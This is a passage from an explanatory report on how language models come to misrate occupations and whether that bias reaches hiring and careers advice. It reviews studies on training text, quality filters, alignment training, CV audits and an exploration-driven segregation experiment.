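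## Tracing the distortion to training text, filtering and alignment

Gmyrek and colleagues measured how far GPT-4's ratings of occupations differed from British opinion, but they did not test why. Outsiders could hardly test the causes, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text or the model as it was before alignment training. Most of what we know about causes comes from smaller open models, whose developers release both.

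A distortion can come from the text that people write, from filtering (developers' choice of which pages to keep), or from alignment training. If it comes from the text, it should appear in word counts from unfiltered pages. If it comes from filtering, it should appear in a model trained on the pages a filter keeps but not in one trained on a random sample of the unfiltered pages. If it comes from alignment, it should be absent after pretraining and appear later. Several causes can affect the same occupation, so an auditor needs to measure how much each contributes.

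### Who writes about jobs

People in some occupations write far more online than people in others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) searched a public web archive that many developers use for training and collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creator. About 2.6 million of these belonged to individuals, and software found an occupation or other social role on 78 per cent of the individuals' sites. About 1.1 million sites mentioned a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media, but only 300,000 mentioned one as a healthcare practitioner or technician. Artist, designer, photographer, teacher and writer were among the most common roles.

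Many of these people write to attract customers, so they describe their work favourably. This might explain why GPT-4 overrated digital and marketing jobs, whose workers write a lot online. It might also explain the high rating for charity collectors, if charities publish more about their collections than people who are annoyed by the collectors do. These are guesses, but a researcher could use the public *AboutMe* data to test whether GPT-4 tends to overrate the occupations whose members have the most websites.

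### Stereotypes in word associations

Researchers found occupational stereotypes in text years before ChatGPT. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector and place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) explains how embeddings capture gender. Each time "nurse" shares a context with "she" or "woman", training moves its vector slightly towards theirs, and "engineer" moves towards "his" and "man" in the same way.

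Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the one for "man" gives a gender direction, and subtracting "poor" from "rich" gives a class direction. Kozlowski and colleagues found nurses and nannies at one end of the gender direction, and engineers and lawyers at the other. Words' positions on both directions closely matched the associations people reported in surveys. The class direction is an imperfect measure of prestige, because people can associate a job with money without respecting it. Fuentes and Mueller later used the same idea of subtracting vectors to find a direction for expertise.

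Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared such associations with the workforce. Their score for an occupation was

association with women = distance from words for men − distance from words for women

In embeddings trained on Google News, the share of women in each occupation accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in this score. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored about zero. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on a general crawl of the web also reflected the workforce.

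For some of these occupations, Garg and colleagues also had people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. These ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the score, while the gender make-up of the workforce accounted for 41 per cent. When the researchers put both into one regression, only the ratings still predicted the score. The text therefore matched stereotypes more closely than it matched the actual workforce. The stories that recent models write about workers show the same pattern, though less clearly.

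Word embeddings have no alignment stage, so text alone is enough to produce a stereotyped ordering of jobs. The result for the general web crawl suggests that quality filters aren't necessary to produce it either.

### From the text to the model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, followed these associations into a modern language model, OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. They sampled 100,000 documents from its pretraining text for each of 220 occupations, and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model write about people in the same occupations and compared the results using

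score = average distance between the share of women and 0.5

The score was 0.25 for the text and 0.35 for the model after pretraining, so the model seems to have exaggerated the imbalance. Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from the counting method. Thaler and colleagues counted every gendered word in the text but discarded any model output that contained both male and female words. A story about a builder and his wife would count towards both sexes in the text but would be left out of the model's score.

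The model's share of women in each occupation also correlated strongly with the share in the text. This is good evidence that gender associations come from the pretraining text. But the developers had already filtered that text, so the study cannot separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of filtering.

### What quality filters remove

Developers usually discard pages they consider low-quality, or use fewer of them. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on a random page from each website in their collection. Five score how closely a page resembles text developers consider good. Another applies the simple rules about length, repetition and symbols that Google DeepMind used for its Gopher model. The other four check that a page is in English.

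The researchers then compared each filter's scores with the prestige and pay of the page's author, using American figures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

| What the filter favours | Correlation with prestige | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Text like Wikipedia (classifier) | 0.23* | 0.11 |
| Text like Wikipedia (predictability of the words) | 0.22* | 0.21* |
| Pages like those that Reddit users link to | 0.23* | 0.13 |
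| Pages like those that Wikipedia cites | 0.17* | 0.11 |
| A mix of Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | 0.22* | 0.11 |
| Pages that pass Gopher's rules | 0.11 | 0.21* |

All five filters that compare pages with a reference text gave somewhat lower scores to the pages of people in less prestigious occupations. The English filters showed no significant relationship with prestige. The largest correlation, 0.23, accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, but some occupations fared much worse than others. Using the filter based on Wikipedia, books and Reddit links to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages and 24 per cent of estate agents'. Using it to keep only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages.

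Lucy and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to topic. Wikipedia contains a lot about music, history and science, but few adverts for home inspections. The weak relationship with pay fits this explanation, because historians and composers don't usually earn much but write about topics that Wikipedia covers. The filters can remove more text by people in low-status jobs without detecting status.

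The effect of this filtering on how a model represents those jobs is less clear. Most of what a model learns about home inspectors, for example, may come from text written by house buyers rather than by inspectors. Removing workers' own favourable descriptions might make the model portray their jobs less favourably, but the study trained no models on the filtered text. It also tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine several.

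### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer filters often rate a page's content instead of comparing it with a chosen collection. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected as educational by a classifier trained on ratings from a Meta chatbot, Llama 3 70B Instruct. Developers still use this classifier. In *IMU-1* (2026), web pages had to score above 2.75 out of 5 for the first stage of training and above 3.2 for the next. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes another recent method, MetaRater, which scores pages for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

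No one appears to have tested whether these filters disadvantage pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The closest recent work, *Data Caricatures* (2025), examined how filters treat African American Language. A filter for educational content probably favours teachers and scientists over estate agents. A filter that scores professionalism could also favour high-status jobs, though an electrician's detailed guide to wiring might score well. Running the newer filters on the *AboutMe* pages would be an easy way to settle the question.

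Any such preference would partly depend on how developers mix their sources. *SmolLM2* found that 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu and 40 per cent DCLM, which has more conversational text, worked well.

FineWeb-Edu relies on ratings from a chatbot, Llama 3, so one model's alignment training can influence the next model's pretraining text. If alignment made Llama 3 favour certain kinds of work, a new model could acquire that preference during pretraining. A researcher who compared the new model before and after alignment would then wrongly attribute the preference to what people write.

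### How alignment could change ratings

In a common form of alignment training, developers reward the answers that raters prefer but penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version. In theory, the best trade-off is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose a pretrained model rates a job's prestige at 50, 60 or 70, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. If raters prefer kinder ratings, so that reward/β is 0, 1 and 2 for the three answers, the probabilities become 8, 30 and 62 per cent. The average rises from 60 to 65, and the standard deviation falls from 7.7 to 6.4. A single preference can therefore make ratings both more generous and less varied, as GPT-4's were. In the same way, a preference for condemning crime could push the ratings of criminal occupations to zero, and a preference for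 praising good causes could raise the rating of charity collectors.

These causes are inferred. No study here shows that raters reward kind ratings of jobs, and we could explain almost any pattern by assuming a suitable preference. Generous ratings could also come from text in which people promote their own work, and repetitive ones from the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Alignment is a more convincing explanation for the zeros, because a lot of writing portrays crime bosses as rich and powerful. But a general preference for kindness cannot explain why GPT-4 gave lifeguards less prestige than the public did.

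Alignment does not always make a model give the same answer every time. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked recent commercial models questions from a European values survey, 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15 per cent. Both are finished chat models, so the difference must come from how developers train them or from their default settings.

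### The same model before and after alignment

The best evidence on alignment comes from comparing versions of one model. Most of these comparisons concern gender, and none involve testing prestige ratings against a survey. Thaler and colleagues studied OLMo 7B after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table uses the same score as before, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 0.5 means only one sex.

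| | Pretraining text | Pretrained model | After example answers | After preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and maths | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Police, fire and security | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

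The finished model over-represents women in most occupations, even though its average score is the same as that of the pretraining text. Alignment did more than undo the exaggeration, because it raised the overall share of women and overshot equality in many jobs. Jobs in policing and security went from mostly male to evenly balanced, while cleaning and healthcare support went from balanced to heavily skewed, presumably towards women. Manual jobs remained less female than others, so much of the ordering stayed in place.

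Gadhia and colleagues also found more female characters but the same stereotypes in OLMo 3. Most of the increase came from training on example answers, which raised the odds of a female character to 2.31 times those of the pretrained model. Training on preferences raised the odds to 2.77 times the pretrained model's, and a final stage that rewarded answers a program can check raised them to 3.14 times. The uncertainty ranges for the three figures overlap widely, so the later stages may have added little.

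Both studies used a different prompt for the pretrained model than for the later versions, because a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Some of the shift between the pretrained model and the later versions may therefore come from the change in prompt. Comparisons among the later versions are less affected, because those versions received the same kind of prompt.

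The training data do not fully explain the shift either. In the example answers for OLMo 7B, 61 per cent of the gendered associations with occupations were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this relatively even balance may have raised the share of women, but it cannot by itself explain a female majority. In OLMo 3's example answers, female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the tested occupations were male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the increase.

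Preference training could push a model past an equal gender balance even if its data lean towards men. In OLMo 7B's preference data, the imbalance towards men was 12.8 per cent in the preferred answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. Training moves the model away from the rejected answers and towards the preferred ones, and it may not stop at an equal balance. This might have contributed to the shift in OLMo 7B, but it can't explain why most of the shift in OLMo 3 came before preference training.

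Alignment can also suppress open stereotypes while leaving hidden ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, when the prompt contained only a text in African American English. The strongest open associations went from "aggressive" and "loud" to "brilliant" and "passionate", but "lazy" and "dirty" remained among the hidden ones.

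The two models may differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about alignment than comparing successive versions of OLMo. The adjectives also describe people rather than jobs. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove open racism because they know to look for it, but have no comparable step for hidden racism.

There is little evidence on whether alignment makes models portray occupations more favourably, and some of it suggests the opposite. Gadhia and colleagues used software to score regard, meaning how favourably a story portrays its main character. Regard fell after alignment, by between 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations in stories about women and by more in stories about men. But the prompt for the aligned versions included an instruction to cover the character's challenges, which would make any story less flattering.

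Teachers also scored 2.15 standard deviations higher than mechanics on regard, far more than the 0.2 gap between women and men in the pretrained model. The analysis estimated a single occupation gap across all four versions of OLMo 3, so we can't tell whether alignment widened or narrowed it. Calculating the gap separately for each version, using the existing stories, would give a first answer about how alignment affects the status given to occupations.

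### An experiment to separate the causes

To isolate the effect of alignment, researchers need to give one pretrained model several kinds of alignment training and test every version on the same occupations. *Aligning to What?* (2025) comes close to this by comparing Llama 3 and Mistral models before and after two kinds of preference training, measuring both open and hidden bias about employment. Llama 3's associations changed less if it had trained on example answers before the preference training. The effect of alignment therefore depends on the training steps used, and a result from one model may not apply to another.

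*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested several methods on one model with a shared list of occupations. But the model was a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already aligned, so the study could not show what the original alignment did. It aimed to make the model describe workers with both assertive and caring words, not to compare ratings with public opinion.

A better experiment could start with the pretrained version of OLMo 3 and the occupations from the British survey. Researchers would compare:

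- the pretrained model, with no alignment training
- a version trained only on example answers
- a version trained on example answers and ordinary preferences
- a version trained in the same way, but without any preferences that concern jobs or crime
- a version trained on preferences that favour respectful answers about all work

Researchers should train each version several times, because chance also affects the result. Every version could then complete the same sentence, such as "On a scale from 0 to 100, the average UK resident would rate the prestige of a lifeguard at", which doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The researchers would record the probability of each number and use these to calculate the average rating and its variation.

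For each occupation, they could then split the error in the standardised score into two parts:

total error = (pretrained score − public score) + (aligned score − pretrained score)

Suppose, using invented scores, that the public rates lifeguards at 0.6, the pretrained model at −0.1 and the aligned model at −0.5. The aligned model's total error is −1.1, of which −0.7 was there before alignment and −0.4 came with it. Standardised scores hide changes in level, so the researchers should also report the average rating, the variation and the number of zeros for each version. Alignment could not be the cause of zeros that were already in the pretrained model, but if the zeros disappeared when the researchers removed preferences about jobs and crime, those preferences would be the cause.

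Separating the effect of filtering from that of the text takes more computing, because a model must be pretrained twice on the same source, once with the filter and once without. Developers already do this on a small scale to check whether a filter improves test results. FineWeb-Edu's developers, for instance, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and compared it with models trained on unfiltered text. Having such pairs of models rate the British occupations would take very little computing. But models this small may have learned too little to rank jobs well, so researchers should first check that the models' ratings agree reasonably with the survey.

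## Testing whether it affects hiring

If an employer uses a model to sort applications, a stereotype about who does a job could keep someone from getting an interview. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a survey by the recruitment company ManpowerGroup in which more than 90 per cent of companies used AI in hiring. That figure may include companies that only use AI to write adverts or arrange interviews, so it doesn't show how many let a model score or reject people.

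### Job-picture bias and general preference

A model can disadvantage a woman who applies for an engineering job in two ways. It may associate engineers with men and so rate her as a worse fit (job-picture bias), or it may rate men higher whatever the job (a general preference). Unlike a general preference, job-picture bias hurts women in some occupations and men in others.

A matched-CV test changes only a candidate's name or group in otherwise identical applications. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that labour economists developed it to study human employers, who called back more applicants with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Running the test across many occupations can separate the two kinds of bias, which a test on a single job can't do. The table uses invented figures for three models. Each number is the percentage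 of women the model shortlists minus the percentage of men.

| Illustrative figures | Job with 10% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 90% women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-picture bias only | −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| General preference only | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Both | −2 | +2 | +6 | +2 |

An auditor can estimate the two biases together with

gap = a + b × (percentage of women in the job − 50)

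where a is the general preference and b is the strength of the job-picture bias. For the model with both, a is 2 and b is 0.1, so the gap in the job with 10 per cent women is 2 + 0.1 × (−40), or −2. An auditor who looked only at the average would pass the model in the top row, although it treats men and women differently in two of the three jobs.

The actual workforce is only a proxy for how the model represents a job, and the two may differ. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for ideal candidates for 114 job adverts, and 71 per cent of the candidates were men. Yet when models are asked for stories about workers, they mostly write about women. An auditor should therefore use a hiring prompt rather than a storytelling prompt to measure how the model represents the job.

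Researchers can also change the job description and keep the CVs the same. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), changing the advert's wording lowered women's average score from 7.53 to 6.72 but did not significantly change men's. This is more direct evidence that a model's picture of a job biases its scores than a comparison between occupations would be, because occupations differ in many ways besides who does them.

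### The study of 35,000 CVs

*Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested six models on 98 American occupations. The study grew out of *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), a project at Bocconi University in Milan. The models wrote 35,280 CVs, 60 for each combination of model and occupation, from prompts that differed only in the applicant's gender. They then scored the CVs and suggested salaries.

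The fullest public account of the results is a Russian news report, Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026). The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2. Women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10 per cent of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 per cent. Across all occupations, the gap almost disappeared. This is close to the pattern the table shows for pure job-picture bias.

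In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. Cancelling out can explain why some studies found no bias on average, but not why models in other studies favoured women across a wide range of jobs.

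The gaps are small, but a shortlist can magnify them. In a simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. How much a gap in scores matters depends on how many candidates are close to the cut-off. Suppose that candidates score about 80, so that 2.7 per cent is roughly two points, and that 2.4 per cent of them fall on each point near the cut-off. Lowering everyone's score by two points would then push about 4.8 per cent of candidates below it. (These figures are invented, apart from the 2.7 per cent.)

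For pay, the bias did not cancel out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6 per cent less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. According to Antipov, the difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. The salary suggestions therefore combine a general preference for men with a bias that depends on the job.

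The researchers also tested the writing and the evaluation of CVs separately. The models more often described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a classifier identified the intended gender with 81 per cent accuracy even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender. A CV written by a chatbot may therefore reveal the applicant's gender without stating it. The models also scored the same CV differently when only the gender label changed. This shows, as Guilbeault and colleagues' test of ChatGPT could not, that the wording of the CVs did not cause the whole gap.

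These were controlled experiments in English, and the researchers did not follow anyone's job applications. The experiments are good evidence that models' judgements depend on who usually does a job, but not that employers have hired fewer women because of it.

### Audits that find a general preference

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026, first released in 2025), Rozado found that all 22 models he tested chose women more often than men. He gave each model a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither sex could benefit from having the better CV. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman in about 57 per cent of comparisons. The preference grew when the CVs stated the candidates' gender.

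In a larger audit, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. These models also favoured women, scoring them higher than equally qualified applicants, but they scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that this would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The pattern was similar across job positions, as we would expect from a general preference.

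In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model retrieval*, published by Brookings, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found the opposite for gender. They compared over 550 CVs with 550 job descriptions in nine occupations, putting 80 names on each CV. Men's names had a significant advantage in 52 per cent of the tests and women's in 11 per cent. Black men fared worst, as in An and colleagues' study.

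The different results on gender may be due to the kind of model tested. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn each CV and job description into a vector and rank the CVs by how close their vectors are to that of the job description. Rozado tested chatbots, which have gone through alignment training. This training seems to make them write about women more often, and might also make them favour female candidates. No one has shown this by running the same hiring test on a model before and after alignment training.

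Race and gender can also interact with education. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports a disadvantage for a group that an audit of gender or race alone would not isolate.

### Why the audits disagree

Models differ even on the same task. *Can AI Judge You?* used 400 names, half men's and half women's, associated with five racial and ethnic groups. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups, while MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B showed none. The study found stereotypes when models invented names for workers, but little or no bias on average when they compared candidates with a clear job description. How a model represents an occupation therefore doesn't always affect its decisions.

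In the same study, removing evidence of a required programming skill from applications for a backend engineering job lowered the score, with estimated effects ranging from −1.7 for MiniMax to −10.7 for GPT-OSS. Stereotypes about an applicant may have little influence when the CV clearly contains the main information the employer needs.

Averages can also hide bias in how a model weighs qualifications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built test profiles from real freelancers on the online marketplace Malt. They found minimal discrimination against minority groups on average, but the same signs of productivity counted for more in some groups than in others. Suppose a certificate adds five points to a man's score and two to a woman's. An audit that used only CVs without certificates would miss the difference.

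Stating an applicant's gender can produce a different result from implying it with a name. When the Bocconi researchers replaced the gender label with men's and women's names, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT-5.4 suggested higher pay for women. A label may make gender more prominent in the prompt, but that alone wouldn't determine whether a model suggests higher or lower pay.

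GPT-4 was more biased when choosing between a man and a woman than when judging one person. Rozado's models were too, and they gave women a negligible average advantage when rating one CV at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of decisions about hiring, lending and medical priority. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the applicant's group did.

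Most of the models Rozado tested also substantially favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If a model with no gender bias picks the first candidate 60 per cent of the time, and an auditor always puts the woman first, the model will appear to prefer women by 20 percentage points. Auditors can avoid this error by testing both orders, but an employer who runs each comparison once still gets a decision that depends partly on the order.

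In a large audit, statistical significance is also a poor guide to size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each model 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed in whether the applicant was Black or white, and calculated

gap = percentage of white applicants accepted − percentage of Black applicants accepted

Of 24,024 pairs, Qwen3.5-397B accepted only the white applicant in 543 and only the Black applicant in 792, a gap of −1.04 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. The gap is statistically significant, but race made no difference to the decision in about 94 per cent of pairs. An auditor should report both the net gap and how often the decision changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but still affect individual applicants.

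### How a model can segregate jobs without prior prejudice

The audits so far test stereotypes that models bring to a hiring decision. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago tested whether models form new stereotypes from their own hiring experience. They used a game that psychologists had already run with people.

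The player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player chooses an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and gets a point if it did. The 20 jobs are divided into four types. Doctors and teachers are in one type, for example, and janitors and cashiers are in another. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

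Suppose a player estimates each group's chance of success in a type of job as

estimate = (successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

The estimate for an untried group starts at 1/2. If the player hires a Tufa as a doctor and it goes well, the estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, so the player picks a Tufa for the next such job. After three successes and one failure, the estimate is 4/6, still above the 1/2 for untried groups. But if the first Weki hired as a doctor fails, the estimate for Wekis falls to 1/3, and the player may never hire another. The mistake then lasts, because the player gets feedback only on the people they hire. Each choice is sensible given what the player has seen, but the player explores too little to find out that the groups are equal. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had proposed this kind of explanation for human stereotypes in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally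 Adaptive Exploration*.

Wu and colleagues measured the resulting segregation with an index based on entropy, which is higher the more evenly a group's workers are spread over the four types of job:

segregation index = 2 − average entropy of the groups

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four job types, 1 if each group is split equally between two types, and 2 if each group does only one type. Random hiring scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which are rarely spread evenly by chance.

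| | Segregation index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The leading models segregated the groups more than people did, and newer and larger models did so more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results and so settle earlier on whatever has worked. All these models are now old, so the trend needs testing on models from 2026.

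In most cases, the jobs each group got varied between runs about as much as they did between people. The models were therefore mostly learning from feedback, not from associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was an exception, with much more consistent assignments between runs. The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so some of its high score may come from a preference for certain names or positions in the list.

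The models lost no points by segregating the groups. Since every applicant has the same chance of success, any way of hiring earns an average of 36 points over 40 rounds. The models were told to make as many good hires as possible and had no reason to spread jobs evenly. This is worrying because it shows that an employer can end up with a segregated workforce without prejudice, any real difference between groups, or any loss that would reveal the error.

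When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the models usually tried more groups and segregated them less. With success rates that varied realistically between jobs, GPT-4o's index was 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning. Information about applicants also helped. In a similar task about settling refugees in cities, adding age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoos. Adding a bonus for variety was the most effective change and brought the index for almost all the models below the level of random hiring.

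The game applies best to software that keeps a record of its earlier hires and gets feedback on how they performed. A model that scores each CV in a new conversation gets no such feedback and can't form a stereotype in this way. Real CVs also contain far more useful information than a group name. But an AI agent that fills similar vacancies for months could face much the same problem as a player in the game, since employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done.

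### Do people follow biased recommendations?

Having a person make the final decision protects applicants only if that person is willing to overrule the model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants chose among applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups.

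Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose candidates from that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

This is strong evidence that biased advice can change decisions, because the researchers controlled the bias. The 90 per cent figure is probably near the upper limit, though. Following the system is an easy way to choose between equally good candidates, but a recruiter who sees a clearly better applicant may ignore its advice. The participants also did not have to work with the people they picked.

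Following AI recommendations can also reduce bias if the people making decisions are more biased than the software. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Evaluators rated women lower than men, but this gap closed when they could see the applicants' AI scores. Women were also more likely to complete an application if they expected AI to assess it, and a survey suggested this was partly because they expected human evaluators to be biased. Avery and colleagues calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce a less diverse result than recruitment without AI.

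### Evidence from real recruitment

Avery and colleagues' experiments are closer to real hiring than an audit of invented CVs, but they involved an older tool in one industry. We can't infer from them whether a current chatbot disadvantages women in construction or men in nursing.

Job platforms can affect hiring before anyone applies. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2024) tested four Chinese job boards with pairs of invented profiles that differed only in gender. Among the jobs that a board recommended to only one profile in a pair, those recommended to women advertised somewhat lower pay, asked for less experience, and used much more stereotypically feminine language. These differences arose mainly because the software used gender directly to match people with adverts, and recruiters' reactions contributed little. The systems were in actual use, but they were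 not chatbots, and the study measured recommendations rather than jobs obtained.

Court cases may eventually provide better data. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 job seekers have joined a case alleging that software from Workday, a large supplier of recruitment systems, discriminates by age. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. Outsiders find it hard to study real hiring decisions because applicants usually don't know whether a model scored them, and the records belong to employers and their suppliers.

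A stronger study would randomly assign real applications to screening with or without a model, then compare who got interviews and jobs in each occupation. It should include enough male- and female-dominated jobs to detect biases that cancel out on average.

### Does an occupation's status affect who gets hired?

None of these studies tests whether a model's rating of an occupation's status changes a hiring outcome, and no other study appears to. The Bocconi study links decisions to the share of women in each job, not to the job's prestige. Wilson, Sim and colleagues included high- and low-status jobs, but the researchers set the recommendations themselves. Fuentes and Mueller changed hiring decisions by steering a model's signal for a person's expertise, not for a job's status.

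Existing data could provide a partial test. For occupations that appear in both the Bocconi study and the British survey, researchers could add each job's prestige to the equation for the gap between women and men. This would show whether women do worse in high-status jobs after accounting for how many women already work there, but not whether a model's errors about status were responsible.

Status is more likely to matter through an applicant's previous job. GPT-4 underrated the prestige of lifeguards, so a model with the same distortion might undervalue a lifeguard who applies to become a safety officer. To test this, researchers could write pairs of CVs that differ only in the previous job, such as lifeguard and fitness instructor, and have the model and experienced recruiters score both. They would calculate

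excess penalty = model's penalty for the lifeguard − recruiters' penalty for the lifeguard

If the model takes off six points for having been a lifeguard and recruiters take off two, the excess penalty is four. The researchers could repeat this for several dozen previous jobs and check whether the excess penalty is largest for the jobs whose prestige the model most underrates. They would also need to reword the duties on each CV to control for the different skills that jobs teach, because a lower score for lacking a skill would not be status bias.

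## Testing whether it affects career choice

Someone who asks a chatbot which career to choose can ignore the answer, whereas an applicant can't overrule the software that scores their CV. Biased career advice therefore affects the labour market only if many people ask for it and some of them act on it.

### How many people ask chatbots about careers

Recent British surveys suggest that between a fifth and a third of young people use AI for careers advice. *A tenth of graduates change careers due to AI*, from the careers service Prospects, gives the most direct figure. Nearly a fifth of respondents to its 2025 survey had used tools like ChatGPT for careers advice, and 84 per cent rated them helpful. *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* (2026), from the accountancy firm BDO, gives 29 per cent for people aged 18 to 25, but its question was broader and covered any use of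 AI tools to inform career decisions.

More people use AI to choose what to study. UCAS, which handles UK university applications, surveyed over 4,000 people for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). Of those who used AI, 48 per cent had used it to explore higher education, or about 43 per cent of everyone surveyed. Careers came fourth among the topics they asked about, after courses, recommendations and entry requirements.

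Only 10 per cent of AI users said they trusted it for important decisions. Among those who had used it to explore higher education, 8 per cent said they would probably drop a university from their shortlist if AI gave it a negative response, compared with 48 per cent after a bad open day. These answers may understate AI's influence, since people don't always notice what has swayed them.

Surveys about applying for jobs produce much higher figures. In Prospects' *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents had used AI at some point in the application process and 46 per cent had used it to write a CV or cover letter. But most people who ask for help with a cover letter have already chosen the job, so these figures are weak evidence about the use of AI for careers advice.

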